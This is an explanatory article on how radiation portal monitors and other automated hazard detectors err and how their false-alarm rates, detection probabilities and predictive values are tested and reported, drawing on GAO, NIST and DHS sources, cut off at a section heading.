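# Communicating the Uncertainty of Automated Hazard Detectors to Operators and the Public

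## How a detector decides to raise an alarm, and how it can be wrong

An automated hazard detector measures a physical signal from a vehicle, parcel, person or place and converts it into a result, usually an alarm or no alarm, before a person looks at the raw data. Border agencies use these detectors to find radioactive material in cargo, and airports use them to screen baggage. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning, which means that engineers fit it to a large set of examples instead of writing every rule by hand. All of these systems are sometimes wrong. Communicating their uncertainty means telling the people who act on the results how often the detector raises false alarms and how often it misses hazards, so that an officer who sees a red light has some idea whether to expect a smuggled radioactive source or a harmless load of bathroom tiles.

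Radiation screening at ports is a useful example of how errors arise, because the physics is fairly simple and the US government has published a good deal about it. The main instrument is the radiation portal monitor, a set of sensor panels on either side of a traffic lane. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects what enters the country, had 1,250 of these systems in place in October 2020, according to *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022), a report from the Office of Inspector General at CBP's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). If the radiation in the lane exceeds a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and an officer has to find out why.

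### From counts to an alarm

Most portal panels are large slabs of plastic scintillator, a material that gives off a tiny flash of light when a gamma ray strikes it. A light sensor converts each flash into an electrical pulse, and the electronics count the pulses. The count never falls to zero, because soil, concrete and cosmic rays supply a natural background, so the monitor has to detect an excess over that background. It usually does this by comparing the counts from a passing vehicle with the average background from the moments just before the vehicle arrived, as *Data-based Considerations in Portal Radiation Monitoring of Cargo Vehicles* (Weier, O'Brien and colleagues, 2004) describes.

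Atoms decay at random moments, independently of one another, so the background count varies from second to second even when nothing in the surroundings changes. Counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. Rain and other real changes add slower drifts, which is one reason to keep re-measuring the background.

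Take an invented detector that makes one reading a second. The background averages 400 counts, so the standard deviation is 20. A radioactive source in the lane adds 100 counts on average. Where should the alarm threshold, the signal level above which the detector raises an alarm, go? For averages this large the bell-shaped normal distribution is a decent stand-in for the Poisson. Write $B$ for the background average, $S$ for what the source adds, $T$ for the threshold, and $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. Then

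$$P_{fa} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - B}{\sqrt{B}}\right), \qquad P_d = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - B - S}{\sqrt{B + S}}\right)$$

The false-alarm probability, $P_{fa}$, is the share of hazard-free measurements that set off an alarm, and the detection probability, $P_d$, is the share of real hazards that do. A threshold of 460 is three standard deviations above the background, which gives a $P_{fa}$ of about 0.00135. At 3,600 readings an hour, the detector will raise about five false alarms every hour when no source is present. With the source present, the average reading is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22.4, so the threshold is 1.8 standard deviations below the average and $P_d$ is about 0.96.

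| Threshold (counts) | Pfa per reading | False alarms per hour | Pd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 0.023 | 82 | 0.996 |
| 460 | 0.00135 | 5 | 0.96 |
| 480 | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Moving the threshold from 460 to 480 cuts false alarms from five an hour to about one every nine hours, but the detector then misses the source about 19 times in 100 instead of 4. The normal approximation slightly understates the probability of a false alarm because the true Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail, and the exact Pfa at 480 is nearer 0.00005. A detector has no single Pd, because Pd depends on the source and the conditions. A stronger source would move every figure in the last column towards 1.

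*False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (Leber and Pibida, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists two common requirements in American standards for this equipment: no more than one false alarm in 1,000 occupancies (one occupancy is one vehicle or person passing through), or no more than one every two hours. The invented detector exceeds the two-hour limit by a factor of ten at 460 and meets it comfortably at 480.

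Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve, with Pfa along the bottom, Pd up the side and one point for each threshold. It is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from wartime radar. The four rows of the table are four points on one such curve, and changing the threshold only moves the detector along it. Getting onto a better curve takes more information, which a longer count can provide. Over three seconds instead of one, the background would average 1,200 counts with a standard deviation of about 35, and the source would add 300. A threshold four standard deviations above the background, equivalent to 480 for the one-second reading, would catch the source more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Detection improves because the signal grows in proportion to time, while the random scatter grows only as its square root. But traffic has to keep moving, which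 limits the counting time. Paff, Di Fulvio and colleagues, in *Radionuclide identification algorithm for organic scintillator-based radiation portal monitor*, put the measurement time at about three seconds per passage, and a moving source is close to the panels for only part of that.

Both kinds of change have happened at US ports. In July 2009 a new type of portal monitor under field test produced too many false alarms for certain nuclear materials, and each one required CBP to take disruptive extra precautions. The planned remedy was to make the monitor less sensitive to those materials, according to *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. This would move the monitor along the curve, and GAO objected that it would give up some of the capability the new monitors were supposed to add.

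The other change, made from 2014 onwards, was to the portals' settings. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which had installed the portals, announced in a press release, *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), that the revised settings had cut alarms by an average of 78 per cent at seaports and 44 per cent at land crossings, over 230,000 fewer a year. The old settings gave most weight to the total amount of radiation, while the new ones rely on the energies of the gamma rays and are adjusted to each portal's traffic. *US Ports See Improved Radiation Detecting* (2016), Marine Link's reprint of the full text, reports a saving of more than 57,000 hours of processing a year, or roughly a quarter of an hour per alarm avoided. The laboratory also says that the portals now detect threats better, which would mean a better curve, but this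 is hard to judge from outside because the release gives no detection probabilities and the laboratory was describing its own work.

### The kinds of error

Weier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted alarm. One is the statistical anomaly, a random jump in the count when nothing unusual is in the lane. The other is caused by something real but harmless, and their example is kitty litter, which contains naturally radioactive minerals. The clearest names for these are *statistical false alarm* and *nuisance alarm*.

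Counting for longer or taking a second reading gets rid of statistical false alarms. At the 460 threshold, the chance that two independent readings in a row both exceed it by luck is about two in a million. Neither measure prevents nuisance alarms, because a truck full of ceramic tiles will set off the detector again, and longer counting only makes that more certain. Raising the threshold enough to prevent the tile alarm would also make the detector miss any hazard of similar strength. It helps instead to find out what the radiation comes from.

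Medical patients are the other major cause. Paff and colleagues cite an estimate that a patient scanned with technetium-99m, the isotope used in over 90 per cent of US nuclear-medicine procedures, can set off a portal for up to 3.4 days. The isotope's half-life is six hours, so physical decay alone cuts its activity by a factor of about 12,000 over that time.

Alarm terminology varies between agencies, which makes published figures easy to misread. Weier and colleagues use "false alarm" only for the statistical kind. IAEA's *Expert Support in the Assessment of Alarms and Alerts*, draft guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, sorts alarms into false, innocent and non-innocent. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) uses "false positives" and "nuisance alarms" for the same thing. For a person who has to act, the useful definition of a false alarm is any alarm with no hazard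 behind it, whether statistical or nuisance. But the requirement of one in 1,000 that Leber and Pibida quote refers to alarms in the absence of any source, so a portal can meet it and still alarm several times as often when trucks carrying tile pass through.

A *miss* is a real hazard that sets off no alarm. In the worked example, misses occur purely by chance, when the background and the source are both low in the same second. Nobody at the port notices a miss and alarm logs don't record them, so evidence about Pd has to come mainly from tests with known sources.

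*Wrong identification* happens at a later stage, when the instrument correctly detects radiation but names the wrong radionuclide (the specific radioactive isotope). *DHS Regional Reachback* (Bowerman, Archer and colleagues, 2008) describes a case from February 2008 in which police trying out new equipment checked a truck whose papers listed cobalt-60, a common industrial isotope, and their handheld instrument reported cobalt-57. The specialists they consulted judged the shipment harmless because the recorded data fitted the declared cobalt-60 and the police knew the shipper. The specialists never worked out why the instrument had reported cobalt-57, since nothing prominent in the data suggested it.

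Identification is harder than detection because it has to spread the same few counts over many energy bins and read the shape of the spectrum, while detection can use the total count. In one three-second test by Paff and colleagues, a moving source raised the total to 3,556 counts against an expected background of 2,062, an excess too large to be chance. Yet after they subtracted the background, each energy bin held on average fewer than 50 counts, and at that level random scatter badly blurs the shape. Plastic detectors make identification even harder because gamma rays tend to leave only part of their energy in the plastic.

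### How many alarms, and how many real ones

Most of the radiation that portals detect comes from harmless sources. For cargo arriving by sea, U.S. Customs and Border Protection attributes it "in the vast majority of cases" to natural sources in goods such as fertilizer, ceramics and concrete. Paff and colleagues put the number of US portal alarms at hundreds of thousands a year, nearly all of them nuisance alarms. They compare this with the handful of interdictions of nuclear and radiological material that countries report worldwide each year.

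The fullest official total is older. In *An Examination of the Maritime Nuclear Smuggling Threat*, Owen (2016) told Congress on CBP's behalf that the portals had scanned more than 1.2 billion conveyances and produced more than 3.9 million alarms between 2002 and May 2016. That is about one alarm per 300 conveyances, or about 280,000 a year on average, though the revised settings should have greatly reduced the yearly number since. Owen added that CBP had successfully adjudicated all the alarms, meaning that officers settled the cause of each. He did not say how many were real, and his statement can't cover misses, which raise no alarm. The probability that an alarm is real depends on how rare hazards are as well as on Pfa and Pd, but the raw totals already suggest that an officer could work at a portal for a whole career without encountering a smuggled source.

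### What happens after an alarm

The DHS Office of Inspector General notes that CBP's rules require officers to resolve every confirmed radiation alarm by identifying its cause and assessing the threat. Owen's testimony gives the steps. The vehicle goes to secondary inspection, and the driver and passengers get out. An officer checks whether a medical isotope explains the alarm, using a handheld radioisotope identifier, which sorts gamma rays by energy and compares the pattern with those of known radionuclides. If not, the officer takes the portal's printout, scans all the way around the vehicle to find where the radiation is coming from, and uses the handheld there to identify the radionuclide. The results go to CBP's Teleforensic Center for technical analysis.

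In GAO's 2008 account, secondary inspection includes a pass through a second portal, which should eliminate nearly all the statistical false alarms. GAO also says that officers who still can't explain an alarm consult CBP's laboratory scientists or search the container by hand. They need those options because handheld detectors are small, which limits how well they can identify material. Bowerman and colleagues report that studies from 2004 and earlier found the common sodium iodide handhelds less than 50 per cent accurate. That figure is out of date (Owen described a programme to replace the whole stock), but it explains why the agencies have human experts back up the instruments.

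State and local police can call a similar line, known as *reachback*. In the DHS programme that Bowerman and colleagues describe, two specialists on call at any hour analyse the data separately, confer, and should give an answer within 30 minutes of receiving the data. Meanwhile, a separate DHS centre checks licences and intelligence. *The Importance of Technical Reachback in the Adjudication of Radiation Alarms (2009)*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that without such support operators would face an unacceptable number of emergency responses and long delays in resolving alarms. The IAEA draft adds that remote experts take difficult analysis away from people working in field conditions, where mistakes are more likely.

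### Where machine learning comes in

Software can also make the alarm decision. As the vehicle passes, a model takes the counts in several energy bands, rather than just the total, and returns a score. Weier and colleagues were already examining a simple, hand-built related method in 2004, using ratios between energy bands. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold, so Pd, Pfa and the curve between them apply just as before, however elaborate the model. A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90 per cent chance of a hazard.

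Software can also identify the radionuclide. The algorithm of Paff and colleagues uses template matching, which is simpler than a trained neural network but shows how such software works and fails. It converts the measured pulse heights into a cumulative curve, uses a Fourier transform to summarise the curve's overall shape, and treats the result as a direction in a space of many dimensions. It then computes the angle between that direction and the one for each radionuclide in a reference library, and picks the radionuclide with the smallest angle. Unless the developers also set a largest acceptable angle, an algorithm of this type will always name a radionuclide, even when the true material is missing from its library. Radionuclides with similar curves are also hard to tell apart. The curves of technetium-99m and iodine-123, both medical isotopes, are very similar, and the algorithm misidentified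 technetium in two of 30 runs in the harder of two test sets, which had fewer counts per run.

In anomaly detection, a model learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it. *Analysis of Background Gamma-Radiation Amplitude Variation at U.S. Ports of Entry (2014)*, from Sandia National Laboratories, lists "pattern detection in traffic" among the uses of data from US border crossings. An alarm of this type indicates that something is unusual but does not identify the material, and most unusual cargo is legal. When a port starts handling a new product, it could have repeated nuisance alarms until someone refits the model.

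CBP's most recent public plans for artificial intelligence concern scanners that image the contents of vehicles and containers. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, Sabatino (2026) told Congress that the agency intends to use AI to reduce the manual reading of these X-ray and gamma-ray images. Its large scanners made over 17 million of them in fiscal year 2025. The testimony does not extend the plan to portal alarms.

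### Who needs to know about the errors

When an alarm sounds, the operator at the lane has to decide how thoroughly to search, when to believe the handheld, and when to call an expert. It helps to know what usually causes alarms on this kind of traffic and how far to trust the name on the screen. The operator also has to use judgement when a truck passes without an alarm, since an officer may have other reasons to suspect it.

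A supervisor or incident commander decides whether to close a lane, hold a ship's cargo or call out a national response team. These steps are disruptive, but failing to take them may do far more harm, so the commander needs to know how much the follow-up checks have already ruled out. Staffing also depends on the expected number of alarms per shift. Leber and Pibida suggest setting a false-alarm requirement by first asking how many alarms the staff could handle in eight hours.

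Whoever buys the equipment has to choose a point on the curve years in advance and then accept the result. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) reported that DHS was planning to buy improved portals for busy ports, aiming to cut nuisance alarms by 99 per cent. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reported that the new monitors were more than three years late and that those under test had higher nuisance alarm rates than the ones already in use. DHS later dropped the second phase of the purchase. Buyers need to know what a test covered, because a low false-alarm rate on an empty lane does not guarantee a low rate on real cargo.

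The public mostly hears about detectors when one has found something, and people then have to decide whether to change what they do. In August 2025, US food safety officials warned of possible contamination in shrimp sold at Walmart in 13 states, after CBP had found radioactive caesium-137 in shipping containers at four ports (The Washington Times, 2025). A test of one breaded shrimp product had confirmed contamination. The officials also said that no product that tested positive had entered the food supply, so shoppers who had already bought shrimp had to reconcile that assurance with the warning.

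## Measuring error rates and stating how well they are known

The worked example above produced exact values of Pd and Pfa because it fixed the background and the strength of the source. With a real detector nobody knows the true values, so testers have to estimate them by sending vehicles through the lane, some with a known source on board and some without, and counting the alarms. Chance affects that count. A detector that catches 90 per cent of sources in the long run has a 59 per cent chance of catching all five in a five-run test, so a reported score of "100 per cent" may mean little.

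In a sound test, therefore, the buyer first writes down a testable requirement. Before the trials begin, the tester works out how many are needed and how many errors the detector may make and still pass. Afterwards, the tester reports the result as a range, together with the test conditions.

### Requirements and risks

No finite test can establish with certainty that a detector gives no more than one false alarm in 1,000 occupancies. Leber and Pibida therefore insist that the requirement also state how much risk of a wrong verdict the buyer will accept. Their example is a false-alarm rate of at most 0.001 "with 95 % confidence", which means that a detector that exceeds the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

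A test can harm the buyer by passing a bad detector, or lose the manufacturer a deserved sale by failing a good one. Statisticians call the probability of passing a bad detector the *consumer risk* and the probability of failing a good one the *producer risk*. For a portal, consumer risk is the chance that CBP installs equipment that sends too many trucks to secondary inspection. The confidence level is one minus the largest consumer risk that the buyer will accept. Leber and Pibida note that physical scientists usually accept a risk of 5 per cent by default and medical researchers often 1 per cent or less, and they advise DHS to choose its figure based on its own goals.

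How hard a test is to pass depends heavily on whether the tester starts by assuming that the detector is good or bad. Leber and Pibida assume that it is bad unless the data show otherwise. A detector that fails their test may still be good, because there may have been too little evidence to show it. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a companion guide from NIST, works through a test in which the tester assumes a Pd of at least 0.95 and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence against it, which in 20 runs means 16 detections or fewer. A detector with a true Pd of 0.8 would pass this test 41 per cent of the time. If the tester instead assumes that the detector is bad, proving a Pd of 0.95 takes 59 detections in 59 runs. Both tests use the conventional 5 per cent significance level, so a buyer who sees only that figure can't tell which of them the detector passed.

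### How many trials a false-alarm test needs

Take the common requirement of at most one false alarm in 1,000 occupancies, with 95 per cent confidence, and the simplest acceptance rule, which is that the detector passes only if it raises no false alarms at all. The bad detector most likely to slip through is one right at the limit, with a Pfa of 0.001. It stays silent on a single source-free occupancy with probability 0.999, and on $n$ independent ones in a row with probability $0.999^n$. The tester wants this to be 5 per cent or less:

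$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2$$

The smallest whole number that meets the requirement is 2,995, which matches the entry in Leber and Pibida's table. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so dividing 3 by any small limit gives a quick estimate of the number required.

Some detectors have no sensor to register when a vehicle is present, and they evaluate their surroundings continuously. For these the requirement is a rate per hour, commonly one false alarm per two hours, or 0.5 an hour. If false alarms arrive at random at that rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of none in $t$ hours as $e^{-0.5t}$, and

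$$e^{-0.5t} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{0.5} \approx 5.99 \text{ hours}$$

Leber and Pibida's table has six hours, again with no false alarms allowed.

These are the shortest possible tests, and a manufacturer can easily fail them with a good detector. The invented detector at its threshold of 480 raised about one false alarm every nine hours, far better than the requirement, yet it would fail the six-hour test about half the time. A longer test that allows a few false alarms reduces this problem. For the per-hour requirement, Leber and Pibida's table allows ten false alarms in 34 hours, and the same detector would pass that test more than 99 per cent of the time. The table below shows the effect for the limit of one in 1,000. The first two columns come from Leber and Pibida, and the others follow from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of alarms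 in a series of independent trials.

| Source-free occupancies | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if true Pfa is 1 in 10,000 | If 1 in 2,000 | If 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 92% | 31% | 5% |
| 7,752 | 3 | 99% | 46% | 5% |
| 16,959 | 10 | over 99.9% | 77% | 5% |

The buyer has the same protection in every row. Extra trials make a good detector more likely to pass, but even with almost 17,000 occupancies, a detector twice as good as the requirement fails the test about one time in four. A manufacturer who wants to pass reliably has to build a detector several times better than required.

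Leber and Pibida stress that the tester must set the number of trials and the acceptance rule beforehand and not change them. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm in its 2,995 occupancies, and the tester, instead of failing it, continues to 4,742 and applies the more lenient rule in the second row. Each rule alone has a consumer risk of 5 per cent, but using one after the other gives a bad detector two chances to pass, and the risk for a detector exactly at the limit rises to about 7.6 per cent. A tester who keeps extending the trial until the detector passes will accept far more bad detectors than the stated confidence level implies.

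### Stating the detection probability as a range

The same reasoning applies to detection, with misses in place of false alarms. If the detector detects the source in every run, the number of runs needed to show a given Pd at confidence level C is log(1 − C) / log(Pd) (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009, *Pass-Fail Testing*). At 95 per cent confidence, this is 29 runs for a Pd of 0.90, 59 for 0.95 and 299 for 0.99. Gilliam and colleagues warn that very strict requirements can need impossibly many trials, and they advise looking for another verification method in such cases. One option, which Lu recommends, is to record a measured quantity, such as response time, instead of just a pass or fail. If a standard statistical model fits those measurements well, fewer runs can give the same precision.

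Suppose a detector catches its source five times out of five. If its true Pd were $p$, the probability of five successes would be $p^5$. The lower bound on Pd at 95 per cent confidence is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5 per cent, which is the fifth root of 0.05, or about 0.55. At 90 per cent confidence, the bound is the fifth root of 0.10, or about 0.63. When GAO reviewed a set of five-run tests in 2008, it described the result as a probability "no less than about 60 percent". The body of its report gives the confidence level as "9 percent", an evident misprint. A bound of 60 per cent fits a level slightly above 90 per cent. The table gives the bound for perfect scores in tests of three lengths.

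| Confidence level | Lower bound on Pd after 5 of 5 | After 20 of 20 | After 60 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 92% | 97% |
| 90% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| 95% | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| 99% | 40% | 79% | 93% |

A bound without its confidence level therefore means very little, especially for short tests. Gilliam and colleagues give the example of a test with 29 correct results in 30. The manufacturer can correctly claim a Pd above 0.95 with 44 per cent confidence, above 0.90 with 81 per cent, or above 0.85 with 95 per cent. An advertisement that printed only "above 0.95" would be making the claim with the lowest confidence of the three.

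When the detector misses some of the runs, testers usually report a *confidence interval*. Lu's main example is 17 detections in 20 runs, a score of 85 per cent, for which the exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, gives a 95 per cent interval of 62 to 97 per cent. The lower end is the Pd at which the chance of 17 or more detections is 2.5 per cent, and the upper end is the Pd at which the chance of 17 or fewer is 2.5 per cent. If the buyer only cares whether Pd is high enough, a one-sided bound is more useful. Lu's figures give a Pd of at least 66 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, or at least 70 per cent with 90 per cent confidence.

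Introductory textbooks often teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation. It works badly with so few runs. For 17 out of 20 it gives 69 to 101 per cent, and for five out of five it gives 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains after five runs. Lu recommends exact or Bayesian methods for tests with fewer than about 20 to 40 runs.

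A confidence level of 95 per cent means that if testers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an exact interval each time, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true Pd. This isn't quite the same as a 95 per cent probability that the true Pd lies in the one interval they have. A Bayesian interval does support that interpretation, but to compute it testers must first specify how plausible each value of Pd was before the test, and they should tell readers what they assumed.

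Narrow intervals require many test runs. Lu's approximate formula gives about 49 runs to estimate a probability of detection near 85 per cent to within ten percentage points either way, and about four times as many to halve the interval's width. Each combination of source and cargo needs its own set of runs, so test planners are always tempted to test many combinations with only a few runs each.

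### The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal

DHS gave in to this temptation in 2007, for a sensible reason, and then reported the results badly. The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP) was a new portal monitor meant to identify radiation sources as well as detect them, so that harmless cargo could pass without a second inspection. In July 2006, DHS's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) awarded three manufacturers contracts worth up to $1.2 billion. Congress then barred full-scale production until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the monitors offered "a significant increase in operational effectiveness".

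DNDO ran two sets of tests in Nevada in early 2007. Phase 1, with 15 to 60 runs per test, was meant to support the production decision. Phase 3 had only one to ten runs per test, because its purpose was to try a wide range of materials and find faults in the identification software. (Phase 2 was the writing of the Phase 1 report.) DNDO stated in its plan that it would not use Phase 3 to support the decision. In September 2007, GAO told Congress that the Phase 1 methods were biased, because DNDO had made preliminary runs with the same sources and let the manufacturers adjust their machines before the real test. At the same hearing, DNDO's director said the Secretary could take Phase 3 into account after all.

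GAO's 2008 review examined how DNDO had reported those Phase 3 results. In one passage, DNDO wrote that the ASPs correctly identified a type of material between 34 and 50 per cent of the time. GAO pointed out that the range was about 15 to 85 per cent for the 50 per cent figure and about 10 to 65 per cent for the 34 per cent figure. It called the wider range too broad to be of much value in predicting real-world performance. Ranges this wide are expected from so few runs, since a score of four out of eight gives an exact interval of 16 to 84 per cent.

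The small number of runs weakened comparisons between machines even more. DNDO repeatedly called the three manufacturers' monitors "statistically indistinguishable", but this may only mean that the test was too small to separate them, not that they were equally good. If one monitor scored five out of five and another two out of five, the difference would not be significant at the 5 per cent level on a standard test (Fisher's exact test). DNDO also said that the handheld identifiers performed poorly compared with the ASPs. In one case the scores were about 10 and 50 per cent, but GAO judged that the difference might be due to chance for three of the five types of material. The executive summary said that the ASPs' detection limits were equal to or better than those of the existing portals. It didn't mention that this result came from a single source material, or that the existing portals had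 apparently done better on some others.

DHS strongly disagreed with the review. It said that DNDO had already disclosed the small samples, having explained near the start that it had chosen variety over repetition, and that repeating the caveat throughout would have been unwieldy. It argued that the Secretary had to consider all the available results, since leaving some out would invite accusations of "cherry-picking". It also complained that GAO had ignored the breadth of the test campaign, which DHS considered the most comprehensive ever conducted on radiation detection equipment.

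The first objection is partly fair. DNDO had warned that small samples "induce large uncertainties", and GAO acknowledged that the graphs showed the ranges. But the text and the executive summary stated the findings without qualification, and a Secretary deciding on a very large purchase is more likely to read those than to study the error bars. GAO wanted the range given alongside the percentage, which takes up half a line, rather than a caveat on every page. The two sides disagreed less about cherry-picking than it seemed, because GAO accepted that all the results could be considered and asked that the weak ones count for less. The breadth of the campaign does not improve precision, since a hundred tests of five runs each still leave every individual result imprecise. DHS did agree to disclose the limitations of later tests.

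Results from small samples can still be reported accurately. Sandia National Laboratories ran its own "special tests" of the ASPs at about the same time, also with few runs each, to look for weaknesses. Sandia said it had never intended these tests to show that the monitors met their requirements, and GAO judged its account accurate.

The next round, which began in 2008, was much better. DNDO did not let the manufacturers help run the performance tests, and CBP officers took part, so the handhelds got a fairer trial. DHS had also turned the vague phrase in the law into six measurable criteria. One of them, as GAO summarised it in 2013, required the ASP to send at least 80 per cent fewer trucks to secondary inspection than the existing portals when natural radioactivity was the only source in the cargo. GAO's main complaint by then was that the criteria for detecting weapons material required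 only a marginal improvement, while each ASP would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, compared with $308,000 for a standard portal.

GAO told Congress in June 2009 that performance was mixed. One manufacturer had fallen behind because of severe problems. The other reached a trial at working ports, but CBP suspended the trial after two weeks because the new monitor was sending more vehicles to secondary inspection than the old ones. Further field trials in 2009 and 2010 also failed. The ASP raised too many alarms on goods such as kitty litter and granite, and it sometimes failed to switch on or to run for a full day of testing. In July 2011 DNDO's director told Congress that the department would not seek certification, after spending roughly $230 million over five years, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011). The Secretary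 formally cancelled the programme that October, and GAO attributes the decision to the failure of three rounds of field trials.

If the Phase 3 report had included accurate uncertainty intervals, the Secretary would have seen how little was known in 2008. Those intervals would not have predicted the ASP's later failures on real cargo and in daily operation, because the Phase 3 runs in Nevada did not test either.

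### When test conditions differ from field traffic

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among repeated trials under the same conditions. Gilliam and colleagues state that the trials must be independent and the probability of detection must stay constant. Even a narrow, correctly calculated interval can give the wrong idea of how a detector will perform at a port.

A source-free test cannot reveal nuisance alarms, however long it runs, so the false alarm rate in the field can be much higher than the rate in the test. For example, a portal could pass the 2,995-occupancy test and then go to a port where two in every 100 trucks carry tiles radioactive enough to set it off. Officers there would see at least 20 false alarms per 1,000 trucks, twenty times the limit the portal met in the test.

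Averages over unlike cases can be similarly misleading. If a detector catches one source in 30 runs out of 30 and another in 18 out of 30, the combined score is 80 per cent, with an interval of roughly 68 to 89 per cent. On this evidence, neither source has a Pd near 80 per cent, so the two results are better reported separately. Repeated runs can also be less informative than they look. Thirty passes by the same truck on one dry afternoon share the same cargo, weather and background, so they provide little information about how much performance varies between trucks or days.

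GAO found that in Phase 1 the manufacturers had adjusted their machines to the test sources. The equivalent mistake with a machine-learning detector is to test it on examples used to train it. In both cases the score will usually be too high, and the interval around it will be centred on the wrong value. The best protection is to hold back test items that the developers have never seen. Sandia's special tests did this, and neither the manufacturers nor the people operating the monitors knew what was in the containers.

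False alarm rates are easier to measure under real conditions than detection rates. Practically every alarm in ordinary traffic is false, so a few weeks of normal operation will give a good estimate that includes nuisance alarms. For detection, DNDO officials told GAO that performance tests could not reproduce the wide variety of cargo entering the country, and that nobody could place weapons material in real cargo during a field trial. DNDO therefore turned to *injection studies*, which are computer simulations of how a monitor would respond to a threat object inside a container. It then decided not to finish these studies before the certification decision, even though delays elsewhere had left time for them, and GAO objected. A simulation's accuracy depends on its model of the detector, so its results should appear separately from those of physical tests.

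### A good performance statement and a bad one

All of this fits into a short statement, as in the example below for an invented portal. The claims in the left-hand column come from the same tests as those on the right, and a supplier could defend them as accurate, but a buyer who relied on them would be unprepared for the first week of operation. Some details about the source may have to stay secret, but that is no reason to leave out the interval. The Phase 3 report was classified, and GAO removed the names of the materials from the passages it quoted, but it could still publish the ranges.

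| | Bad statement | Model statement |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Detects 95 per cent of threats." | "The portal raised an alarm on 57 of 60 passes with one test source (95 per cent). With 95 per cent confidence, its Pd for this source under these conditions is at least 87 per cent." |
| False alarms with no source present | "False-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent." | "The portal raised one false alarm in 4,742 passes. With 95 per cent confidence, its Pfa on such passes is at most 0.1 per cent." |
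| False alarms on ordinary traffic | (nothing) | "In two weeks at one seaport the portal raised 120 alarms on 6,000 trucks (2.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 2.4). Officers found no hazard behind any of them. With similar traffic, a lane that handles 400 trucks a shift should expect about eight alarms a shift." |
| Conditions | (nothing) | "The test team used one portal, with software version 4.2 and the alarm threshold planned for service, at normal lane speed. The team set the number of controlled passes and the pass marks beforehand. The manufacturer did not see the test source." |
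| Limits | (nothing) | "The team did not test other sources or other ports. These figures no longer apply if anyone changes the software or the threshold." |

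## Working out how likely it is that an alarm is real

An officer who hears an alarm wants to know the chance that there is a source in the lane. Pd is the chance of an alarm when there is a source, and it can be high even when few alarms are real. The invented portal in the model statement above raised an alarm on 57 of 60 passes with a test source, or 95 per cent, but in two weeks of ordinary traffic it raised 120 alarms and officers found no hazard behind any of them.

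The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are real, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of silent results that are hazard-free. Both depend on the detector and on the *base rate*, the share of screened items that contain a hazard.

### Counting the alarms

The simplest way to find the PPV is to imagine a large batch of items and count the true and false alarms. Cazares (2015) does this for an invented air-cargo explosives screener in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The screener has a Pd of 0.90 and a Pfa of 0.05, and 100 of the 10,100 items it screens contain explosives.

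| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

The rows give Pd (90 of 100) and Pfa (500 of 10,000), which Cazares calls the developer's view. The columns give the operator's view. Of the 590 alarms, 90 are real, so the PPV is only 0.15. Of the 9,510 items that raised no alarm, 9,500 are harmless, so the NPV is 0.999.

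That NPV is high mainly because about 99 per cent of the items were harmless before anyone screened them. Even a broken screener that never raised an alarm would have an NPV of 0.99. Comparing the risk before and after screening is more informative. An unscreened item has a 1 in 101 chance of containing explosives, while an item that passes without an alarm has a 1 in 951 chance, which is about nine times lower.

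If $p$ is the base rate, the same arithmetic gives

$$PPV = \frac{P_d\,p}{P_d\,p + P_{fa}(1-p)}, \qquad NPV = \frac{(1-P_{fa})(1-p)}{(1-P_{fa})(1-p) + (1-P_d)\,p}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The denominator of the PPV is the share of all items that set off an alarm, real or false.

Because $p$ appears in the formula, a PPV measured in a test depends on the mix of items the testers chose. *Detecting, identifying, and localizing radiological material in urban environments using scan statistics* (2020) evaluates a radiation-search algorithm on 8,800 runs, of which 4,800 contain a source. If the threshold is so low that every run counts as an alarm, the PPV (which machine-learning papers call *precision*) is still 54.5 per cent. The cargo screener would have a PPV of 96 per cent on that mix, instead of 15 per cent. Cazares suggests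 putting hazards in half the test items, to measure Pd and Pfa efficiently, and then calculating the PPV with an estimate of the base rate in the field.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

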